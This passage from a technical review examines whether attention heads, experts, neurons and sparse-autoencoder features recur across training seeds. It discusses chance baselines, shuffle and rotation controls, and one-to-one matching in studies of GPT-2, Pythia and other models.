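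Ranking is still useful for choosing a candidate if the researcher then tests the candidate on something else. In Anthony's main run, state 4 had the most gate wins in training, with 22 of 51. It then won 11 of the 13 test syllogisms, which the ranking did not guarantee. The five-seed table does not give the equivalent counts.

### How the best of many candidates inflates similarity

Passing a threshold is much weaker evidence if the score is the best of many comparisons. If a researcher searches one SAE for the feature most similar to a given feature in another, the closest of thousands of candidates would look more similar than a typical one even if the two SAEs had nothing in common.

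For random directions, the size of this effect is easy to estimate. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In 768 dimensions this is 0.036, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) works out for its own comparisons. The distribution is close to normal, so the chance that a single cosine exceeds $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $n$ candidates, about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The best candidate lies near the point where this number drops to one:

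$$n\,e^{-dt^2/2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

With $d=768$ and 16,384 candidates, the number of features in the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, this gives an expected best cosine of 0.16. That is a slight overestimate, and the more exact formula for the largest of many normal draws in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives about 0.14.

Searching over every pair of features raises the figure again. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the largest cosine among all pairs of $n$ random directions is close to $\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$ when $d$ is large enough. This is about 0.22 for the same $n$ and $d$.

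These chance similarities are too low to undermine the threshold of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues use to decide that a feature has reappeared. The formula understates chance similarity because learned features do not spread evenly through the space, but probably not by enough to matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features effectively occupied only 59% to 65% of the dimensions, and stable ones about 80%. Even if all the candidates were confined to 59% of the dimensions, the formula would give only 0.21.

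Short signatures are much more vulnerable to chance matches. In four dimensions, the size of Anthony's states, the best match to a given direction among five random ones has an expected cosine of 0.58. When a signature is a list of activations, $d$ is the number of inputs. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 unrelated variables with 30 observations each, the largest correlation can reach 0.615 by chance. A researcher who compares 50 neurons on 30 prompts could easily mistake a chance correlation like this for a shared role.

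The same inflation affects whole-layer comparisons, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated models the expected best score can grow with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of layer pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models can seem more alike merely because they have more pairs to search.

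Their remedy is to repeat the whole search on data with no correspondence. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to one picture lines up with the other model's response to a different picture, and take the best score again. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value of the real score $s$ is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\,s^{(k)}\ge s\}}{K+1},$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the best score in shuffle $k$. Twenty shuffles are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. When Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to published evidence that large models converge, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

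The shuffle has to preserve everything except the correspondence, so *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to all layers of the second model at once. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, and that similarity reduces the number of independent comparisons.

### What different baselines rule out

Shuffling the inputs is only one way to obtain a chance baseline, and a match that beats one baseline may fail to beat another.

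| Baseline | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the inputs and repeat the matching | Luck from searching many candidates | Similarity that untrained networks would also show |
| Shuffle the matches between trained components | That almost any two trained components would pass | The advantage of choosing the best partner |
| Rotate one layer at random and repeat the matching | That the layers share information but not individual units | Whether the matched units have the same effect on the output |
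| Repeat the analysis on untrained networks | That the architecture, the inputs or the method produces the result | General effects of training on any data |
| Train on data without the structure of interest | That training on similar-looking data is enough | Which part of the real structure matters |

Li used three of these ideas with SAE features. Shuffling the matches gave 4,608 pairs, and none passed, which shows that trained features are not interchangeable. However, the shuffled partners were not chosen by matching, as the real partners were. The other two controls repeat the matching, so their partners are chosen that way too. One replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, and none of its 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. The other trained the second SAE on random data with the same averages and correlations as the real activations.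 One pair in 2,560 passed in one setting and none in another.

Even these controls differ from the real SAEs in more than the property being tested. In one setting, a typical image patch activated 552 features in the trained SAEs and 1,177 in those with random directions. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the denser code.

Rotation asks a harder question than shuffling does. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons over 100 million tokens. With that many inputs, the best chance correlation between unrelated neurons would be tiny, so beating shuffled inputs would show almost nothing. They instead mixed all the neurons of a layer with a random matrix $R$, which approximates a rotation, and searched the mixtures for the best match. A neuron's excess correlation is

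$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other runs, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in run $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Both terms take a maximum over the same number of candidates, so the inflation largely cancels. Because the mixtures contain nearly the same information as the neurons, a large excess means the other runs have a neuron for the role, not just the information spread across the layer.

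Untrained networks can be used to check the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found apparent responses to emotion because they had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

As a parallel, the 2025 paper analyses a language model with random weights on 300 film reviews. Several of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations identified positive reviews better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to attribute to chance, because random weights preserve some information about the words. Only comparing the random model with the trained one can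 show what learning added.

The paper also recommends less drastic baselines, such as reinitialising one block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint. If a head already has the same role in that checkpoint, the role cannot depend on later training.

### A threshold-based test for the five-state network

The five-state network is small enough to retrain hundreds of times on an ordinary computer, so it would be easy to test properly whether its roles recur. A researcher could keep the main run's split of 51 and 13 syllogisms and change only the starting weights. Repeating this with other splits would show how much the recurrence depends on the data.

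The main run can supply the definitions, with thresholds somewhat below its own values:

- **Workhorse:** removing the state lowers the test correlation by at least 0.4. In the main run, state 4 lowered it by 0.58 and state 5, the next largest, by 0.30.
- **Active Oac specialist:** the state puts at least 90% of its own prediction on Oac, has an average gate share of at least 10%, and raises the Oac error by at least half when removed. Another state must be the workhorse. State 1 put about 99% on Oac and raised the error by 94%, but its average gate share is unpublished, so the researcher should check it before adopting the 10% threshold.
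- **Idle state:** removing the state changes the test correlation by less than 0.01. State 3 changed it by about 0.0001.

The main run should not count towards the result, because the thresholds came from it. For each new run, the researcher would count the states that meet each definition, then repeat the count with stricter and looser thresholds.

A suitable baseline is the same network trained after each syllogism has been given the human answers to another one. This preserves how common each answer is but breaks its connection with the premises. If Oac specialists were just as common in these networks, the role would reflect the frequency of the answer rather than anything about syllogisms. The comparison would use only the conditions on Oac and gate share, because the ablation conditions require a network that predicts new syllogisms well.

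The researcher could also test for recurrence without naming any roles. This would mean describing each state by its gate share on each of the 64 syllogisms, then choosing the best of the 120 one-to-one pairings between the states of two runs. The researcher could set the threshold for accepting a pair as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) does when it matches two sets of features that describe the same social-media posts. It shuffles each feature's activations across posts, repeats the matching and accepts only real pairs that score above a high quantile of the shuffled scores.

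Shuffling alone would be too lenient a baseline because syllogisms that share a premise have similar inputs. Two untrained gates would each give such syllogisms similar shares, and shuffling destroys that pattern. Pairs of untrained networks could therefore score above the shuffled baseline without sharing a learned role, so the researcher should match them in the same way and require trained pairs to score higher.

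If most new runs had an active Oac specialist and few of the networks with reassigned answers did, the specialist's recurrence would be a finding about how this network learns syllogisms. If only a third of runs had one, the main run would represent one of several ways to divide the work. The count could also be zero, which is impossible when the role is assigned to whichever state leans most towards Oac.

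## Attention heads and experts compared across seeds

Retraining a large network is expensive, so few studies have compared attention heads over more than a handful of seeds. In one exception, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 transformers to test whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same heads.

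### A stability score for heads

Bali and colleagues used 26 configurations. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, the Adam or AdamW optimiser, and the presence or absence of the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. Each of these had 50 runs on 2 billion tokens. The other two are GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with each optimiser. These had only five runs each, on 9 billion tokens of different text.

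For each configuration, they chose one run as the anchor and scored its heads in four steps:

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt, and compute the cosine similarity between an anchor head's table of attention weights and that of each head in the same layer of the other run.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best-matching head.
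4. Average these best scores over all the other runs.

If $A^m_i(p)$ is the attention table of head $i$ in anchor run $m$ on prompt $p$, and $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, the stability of the head over $N$ runs is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A^m_i(p),A^n_j(p)\big).$$

A head whose best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a stability of 0.8.

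In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the final layer. Other deep configurations had a similar dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. When heads could match across layers, most best matches still came from the same depth, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often. Allowing cross-layer matches raised the scores only slightly, so heads that move between layers explain little of the dip.

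AdamW works like Adam but also shrinks every weight a little at each step (weight decay). Training with it raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the attention-only models, with almost no effect on how well they predicted text. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, so their correlations could only be 1 or −1. In the other 18, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

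They also compared the residual stream between runs using CKA, and its scores were consistently higher than those of the heads. This does not establish that the residual stream is more stable, because CKA and the best cosine between two attention tables are different scales with different chance levels. If it is more stable, that might explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs.

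Finally, they set the output of each anchor head to zero in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, so Bali and colleagues suggest that the most important heads may be the hardest to replicate. The evidence for this is weak, because in a layer of eight heads a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

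### What can raise the score

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a chance baseline, which is needed to interpret the attention tables. Even heads with unrelated behaviour agree to some extent, especially on short prompts, because the tokens at the start of a prompt have few others to attend to.

| Two heads being compared | Similarity on 5 tokens | Similarity on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
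| One attends to the first token, the other to the previous token | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| One attends evenly to all available tokens, the other to the previous token | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Both are untrained, with independent random weights | About 0.9 | Just under 0.8 |

The last row is an estimate for the first layer, based on the published starting weights. Before training, a head's attention scores are random, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, which is too small to produce a strong preference for any token. For a token with many predecessors, the similarity between two untrained heads is about $e^{-0.64^2}=0.66$, and tokens near the start of the prompt raise the overall figure.

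Two untrained heads could therefore score higher than the average head in layer 5 of the trained model, even before the researcher picks the best of eight. The matches in layer 5 may still be meaningful, because trained heads often focus on a few tokens, and chance similarity between focused heads is much lower. But a proper comparison between a score of 0.70 in one layer and 1.0 in another requires a separate baseline for each layer.

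The AdamW result has the same weakness. Smaller query weights give smaller differences between attention scores, which makes attention more even and heads more alike whatever their roles. So weight decay could raise stability without making any role more likely to recur. Comparing different heads within the same run would test this. If AdamW also made those heads more alike, more even attention would account for some of the gain.

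Bali and colleagues compared heads within a run to measure how distinctive they were. The middle layers, where stability was lowest, had the most distinctive heads. The early and late layers had more heads that resembled one another, and matching each head to its most similar head in another run can make such layers look stable.

A layer's score can depend on which run is the anchor. Suppose all eight heads in one layer of the anchor attend evenly to every token, while the other run has one such head and seven with different roles. All eight anchor heads match that one head, so the layer scores 1.0. If the other run were the anchor, seven of its heads would have no good match. Bali and colleagues report each configuration from a single anchor, so readers could not detect this difference from their scores. Their 49 comparisons also share that anchor, so an unusual anchor would affect them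 all.

Matching heads one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm would show whether the two layers contain the same number of each kind of head, and the total would not depend on which run was the anchor. Determining whether near-duplicate heads have separate roles would require a signature that includes each head's output, because eight identical attention tables can be paired in any order.

The gap between the most and least stable layers was slightly smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8, which may also be because there were more candidates to choose from.

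Most of these effects raise scores, so low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Many middle-layer heads really lack a close counterpart with the same attention pattern. It is still unclear whether early heads are much more stable across seeds or just more similar to one another.

### When heads form and where

Attention patterns are only one basis for calling two heads the same. Trott distinguishes five ways in which components of different models can correspond.

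| Kind of correspondence | What a claim about heads would look like |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do this job exist in every run |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | They form after a similar amount of training |
| Relation | They interact with other components in the same way, for example by using the output of the same kind of head |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of weight space, or have a similar geometry |

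Shared function is Trott's minimal standard for treating two components as the same. The other four criteria add detail and can strengthen the case. Configuration is the hardest to compare across seeds because of the permutation and rotation symmetries.

Trott's own study covered position and development. For each head $h$ in 36 Pythia models (nine seeds at each of four sizes), it measured the average attention from each token to the one before:

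$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

Here $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 points in training.

In models of the same size, these heads formed at nearly the same time across seeds. The curves of highest score for two such models had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because any two curves that start low, rise sharply at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The average between models of different sizes was 0.95, even though in larger models the rise began earlier and was steeper, and the peak was higher.

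Trott tracked the maximum score among each model's heads, and some head will always have the highest score. The sharp rise in that score is a real finding, but the curve does not show whether the same head scored highest throughout or how many heads shared the role.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked more closely at the nine seeds of the smallest model, using all 154 available checkpoints. They studied ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For each head, they measured attention from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. The head with the strongest attention to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, the largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000.

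Trott reasonably describes the position of previous-token heads as less consistent than their timing, but the position is far from random. If the head that attends most to the previous token were equally likely to be in any of the model's six layers, the heads from nine seeds would all fall within two adjacent layers only about once in 4,000 times.

The two studies do not confirm each other independently, because they used the same nine networks and the disambiguating word always came immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head would score well. In the main 14-million-weight model, which is a separate run, Rivière and Trott found that the relevant heads were highly sensitive to the position of that word. They acknowledge that these heads may have a simpler role than disambiguation. Ablating the heads reduced that model's performance on the task, but Rivière and Trott did not repeat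 the ablations in the nine seeds.

### Different numbers of the same head

A role can recur in every run while the number of heads that share it varies. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found this across four runs of a language model with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers.

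Some of its heads were induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the current word is "the", an induction head attends to the earlier "cat" and makes it a more likely next word. The head finds that "cat" using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds the preceding token's identity to each token. So in a two-layer model, the previous-token head must be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the heads of each type, numbered from 0 within each layer.

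| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

All four runs contain the three types, but their indices look arbitrary. The same role sometimes has the same index in two runs. For example, head 6 is an induction head in both seed 1 and seed 3. The table contains four such matches, the same number that random numbering would give on average.

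The runs with two previous-token heads are also the runs with two induction heads. Perhaps each induction head uses its own previous-token head, but four runs are too few to tell. With two runs of each kind, the counts would match by chance one time in six.

Matching each head to its most similar head in the other seed would hide the difference in the number of induction heads, because two heads can share the same match. A one-to-one rule would leave one of seed 1's induction heads without a proper counterpart in seed 2.

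Most of the remaining heads help to predict common sequences of three or four tokens, which may have gaps. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call these multigram heads, but they gave that label to every head that did not fit the other types. Such heads therefore recur partly because of how the category is defined.

They also found a way to compare heads by how they develop. Their measure estimates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in one head's weights:

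$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the model's current set of weights, $w$ is a nearby set in which only that head's weights differ, $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the weights can move. A higher value indicates that the head's weights must be set more precisely. Calculating this value throughout training gives each head a curve that can serve as its signature.

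Grouping the heads in the first run by their curves reproduced the types in the table. The same groups also fitted most heads in the other three runs, although they did not separate the current-token head from the rest in seed 3. This is better evidence of developmental correspondence than timing alone, because different types of head in the same run have curves of different shapes.

Wang, Baker and colleagues then compared the same four runs without matching heads. They described each token in its context by 16 numbers, one per head, each measuring whether the head's weights favour or oppose that token as the continuation. They used these numbers to draw a two-dimensional map of the tokens for each run. The maps looked very similar, with word endings, numbers and repeated text in corresponding regions.

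In the first run, a single direction in which all the heads respond together accounted for 95% of the variation. Much of the similarity between the maps may therefore come from what the heads have in common rather than how they specialise. The researchers examined the other three runs less closely and compared the maps by eye. A cluster of spaces and line breaks was present in every run but formed differently in seeds 3 and 4.

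### Experts in a vision model

Evidence on experts is thinner. In the clearest attempt to match them across seeds, *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision network to imitate three larger "teacher" networks. CLIP links images to descriptions, DINOv2 captures fine visual detail, and SAM finds the outlines of objects. Four of the student's layers have 15 experts each, and the router sends each image patch to three of the 15. The router also receives the identity of the teacher the student is imitating.

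For each seed, Tang and colleagues recorded how often the router used each expert for each teacher. They then used Hungarian matching to align the experts of the other seeds with those of the first. The aligned heatmaps showed a similar pattern in every seed. Different teachers used different groups of experts in the early and middle layers but shared experts more in the deepest of the four layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the specialisation is a robust result of their method rather than an accident of one seed.

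The heatmaps do show that experts specialise by teacher in each run. They are much weaker evidence that 15 particular roles recur, because each expert's signature has only three numbers. Suppose that in two unrelated runs every expert prefers one of the three teachers at random. If $n_t$ and $m_t$ are the numbers of experts that prefer teacher $t$ in the two runs, the best one-to-one matching pairs

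$$\sum_t\min(n_t,m_t)$$

experts with a partner that prefers the same teacher. On average this is about 12 of the 15. If the router spreads the work so that each teacher has five experts, all 15 find such a partner. Similar heatmaps are therefore what one should expect once experts specialise by teacher at all, and the router's access to the teacher's identity makes that easy.

Tang and colleagues give no similarity score or chance baseline for the matching, and they do not ablate the matched experts. Their second stage of training would allow a better test, because the student learns tasks such as labelling objects and estimating surface orientation, and the router combines the experts differently for each task. In the run they describe in detail, expert 14 mostly served CLIP in the first stage, then handled 7.2% of the routing for labelling objects and 3.8% for surface orientation in the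 second. The researchers could match experts by teacher alone and then check whether matched experts have similar shares of the routing across tasks, which the matching itself would not guarantee.

In the deepest layer, experts that serve several teachers are less specialised, but this sharing could still be stable, with the same mixture recurring in every run.

### Experts in language models

Studies of experts in language models have used several seeds, but mostly to compare performance. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models from five seeds on fixed data. Across several text collections, the standard deviation of the validation loss was at most 0.05. This measures how reliably the recipe works, but not whether the experts divided the text the same way under each seed.

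*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router across three seeds, scoring how closely related in meaning the tokens sent to each expert were. The average scores differed by only about 0.02 between the routers, so the study attributes specialisation to the training recipe rather than the router. Such an average can show that experts are equally coherent in every run, but not that an expert in one run, such as one for dates, has a counterpart in another.

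Equal performance is particularly weak evidence that two models' experts have the same roles. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), language models with structurally different routing reached the same quality. The paper's explanation is that the experts have about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, so they can adapt to whatever routing they are given. If so, the experts can divide the task in many ways, and the division may well differ between seeds.

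*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* does match experts between models. One of its methods compares the gate weights. Adding the same list of numbers to every expert's gate weights does not change the routing, so the method first subtracts the average:

$$\tilde w_i=w_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j.$$

It pairs the experts one-to-one so that the differences between these centred weights are as small as possible, then aligns the hidden units within each pair. After alignment, the models could be mixed with little loss of performance, which suggests that the experts correspond to some extent. But, as with the wide networks discussed earlier, a low loss barrier does not prove that individual components match. It also doesn't score each pair, so a few experts with no real counterpart could go unnoticed.

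None of these four studies matches experts across runs by comparing the tokens they receive. The generalist might be the easiest role to test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* cites earlier work in which two to five experts handled between 14% and 70% of the routing, whatever the subject of the text. A researcher could define a generalist as an expert that receives more than a fixed share of the tokens in every subject, then count the generalists in each new run. More specialised roles would need longer definitions, since few language-model experts specialise in a single subject.

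## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features compared across seeds

There are far more neurons and SAE features than heads or experts. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 384 attention heads and 98,304 feed-forward neurons. Researchers who compare neurons or features across seeds therefore rarely name each role, and instead count how many components have a close counterpart in another run.

### Neurons in GPT-2

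In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues made the best-known count of this kind, using five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds, and repeated it on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is the neuron's correlation with its best match minus its correlation with the best match in a randomly rotated layer.

In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size, so size alone cannot explain the gap. The threshold is also strict, since a neuron that correlates at 0.8 with its counterpart still fails if the rotated layer reaches 0.35.

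The same neurons tended to recur in every run. The researchers found each neuron's best correlation in each of the other four models, then compared the highest of these four values with the lowest. The average gap was only 0.05 for all neurons and about 0.1 for universal ones.

Most universal neurons had roles that were easy to describe. Some were active on one particular word, some when the previous token contained a comma, and others on medical text or at certain positions in a document. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and, less strongly, to words beginning with it. Universal neurons were active less often than others in their layer but sometimes very strongly, as expected of neurons with a single trigger. Many had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons for the start of a text, so there are fewer distinct recurring roles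 than universal neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their output weights, which determine the tokens that a neuron makes more or less likely. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common after the middle layers. In the last few layers, they were outnumbered by neurons that lower such probabilities. The same broad arrangement of roles by depth therefore recurred in every run, although few individual neurons had a close counterpart in the other runs.

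### How shared features can produce mismatched neurons

Two runs can learn the same features even when few of their neurons match. In superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, each run can mix the same features across its neurons differently.

Longon and colleagues give an example. The neurons of run A combine features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on, while those of run B combine features 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. If the features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are uncorrelated and equally strong, a neuron in run A and its best partner in run B have the correlation

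$$\rho\!\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{f_2+f_3}{\sqrt2}\right)=\frac12 .$$

Both runs contain the shared features in full, but none of these neurons would count as universal, because subtracting any positive baseline brings the score below 0.5. Longon and colleagues prove that recovering the original features exactly would raise the one-to-one matching score to 1, if few features are active at once and the mixtures preserve enough information.

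They then trained identical image networks from different seeds and an SAE on each network. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the scores in the deep layers, as it had in their larger toy networks. Neuron matching therefore understates how much two runs have in common. These experiments do not establish the size of this effect in GPT-2, where some of the unmatched neurons may have no equivalent in other runs.

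### SAEs trained on one model

SAE features may be a better unit of comparison than neurons, but they depend on the SAE's own seed. Researchers can measure this dependence by training several SAEs with different seeds on one fixed model.

Paulo and Belrose used a strict rule to decide whether two SAEs share a feature. They matched the features one-to-one twice, first by their encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, and then by their decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Under this rule, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,768 features on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M.

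The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as the researchers added more SAEs. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, so some features might have no counterpart however many SAEs the researchers trained.

Rarely active features were the least likely to be shared, though some unshared features were active quite often, and some had clear meanings. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy whether the feature would be active. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10.

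Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, was initialised with the same seed. Another team had used these SAEs to match features successfully between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that success, since SAEs with similar starting weights can learn similar directions.

### How often each feature reappears

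Gerasimov and colleagues examined whether every feature is somewhat unreliable or whether some are reliable and others are not, which a single percentage does not show. They used the 96 SAEs mentioned earlier, all for layer 7 of GPT-2. Each kept the 64 largest coefficients for each token. The SAEs trained on the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N=95$ contained a similar decoder direction. If $e_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $k$, the reappearance rate is

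$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces counts as 1 when true and 0 otherwise, so a feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a rate of 0.8. Several features may share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results.

The average rate, about 0.75, is also the average share of features that two of these SAEs would have in common. The distribution of rates had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, meaning that it reappeared in no more than four of the 95 SAEs. In their layer and width comparisons with this model, 45% and 52% of features were stable, and 8% and 10% were unstable. The other 38% to 47% fell between the two cut-offs, so the division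 into two groups is far from complete.

Stable and unstable features tended to have different roles. Descriptions generated by a language model used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

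Gerasimov and colleagues then masked features by setting their coefficients to zero and inserted the altered reconstruction into GPT-2. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while masking a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

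This shows that unstable features contribute little on average. That was almost certain for the group as a whole, because its about 1,600 features are each active on 0.18% of tokens and so make up only three of the 64 features active on a typical token. An average over ordinary text could also miss a feature that matters greatly for a few rare words.

### Comparing SAEs of different widths

Wider SAEs, which have more features, seem to share a smaller fraction of them across seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* also reported that its training was robust to the choice between two seeds. The SAEs in this earlier work were narrower than Paulo and Belrose's and used a sparsity penalty.

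An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives another figure for 32,768 features. All the SAEs in the table are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

| Source | Features per SAE | Model and location | Rule for a shared feature | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | GPT-2, residual stream | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
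| EleutherAI | 32,768 | Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines about 0.7 or more | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer | The same | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,072 | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | The same | 30% |

Besides differing in width, the rows cover three models and two locations within them, and the first row uses a more lenient rule. The SAEs also differ in how long they trained and may differ in how many features they allow to be active at once. The two rows for Pythia-160M differ by 11 percentage points even though their SAEs had the same width and number of training tokens, and neither publication explains why.

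Comparisons that change only the width are more informative, but their results conflict. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features across seeds. That proportion also fell when they allowed more features to be active, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three widths in several models and found no consistent trend in the percentage of unstable features.

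| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The sharing rate also depends on which features are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adopts Paulo and Belrose's rule but treats a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. This threshold identifies features that collapsed during training. If they were counted, an SAE with many collapsed features would have a low sharing rate even if all its working features recurred.

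The number of shared features can also rise while the percentage falls. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800 features, and 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, though these two figures come from different models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict this kind of growth. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common ones first and more of them as it gets wider.

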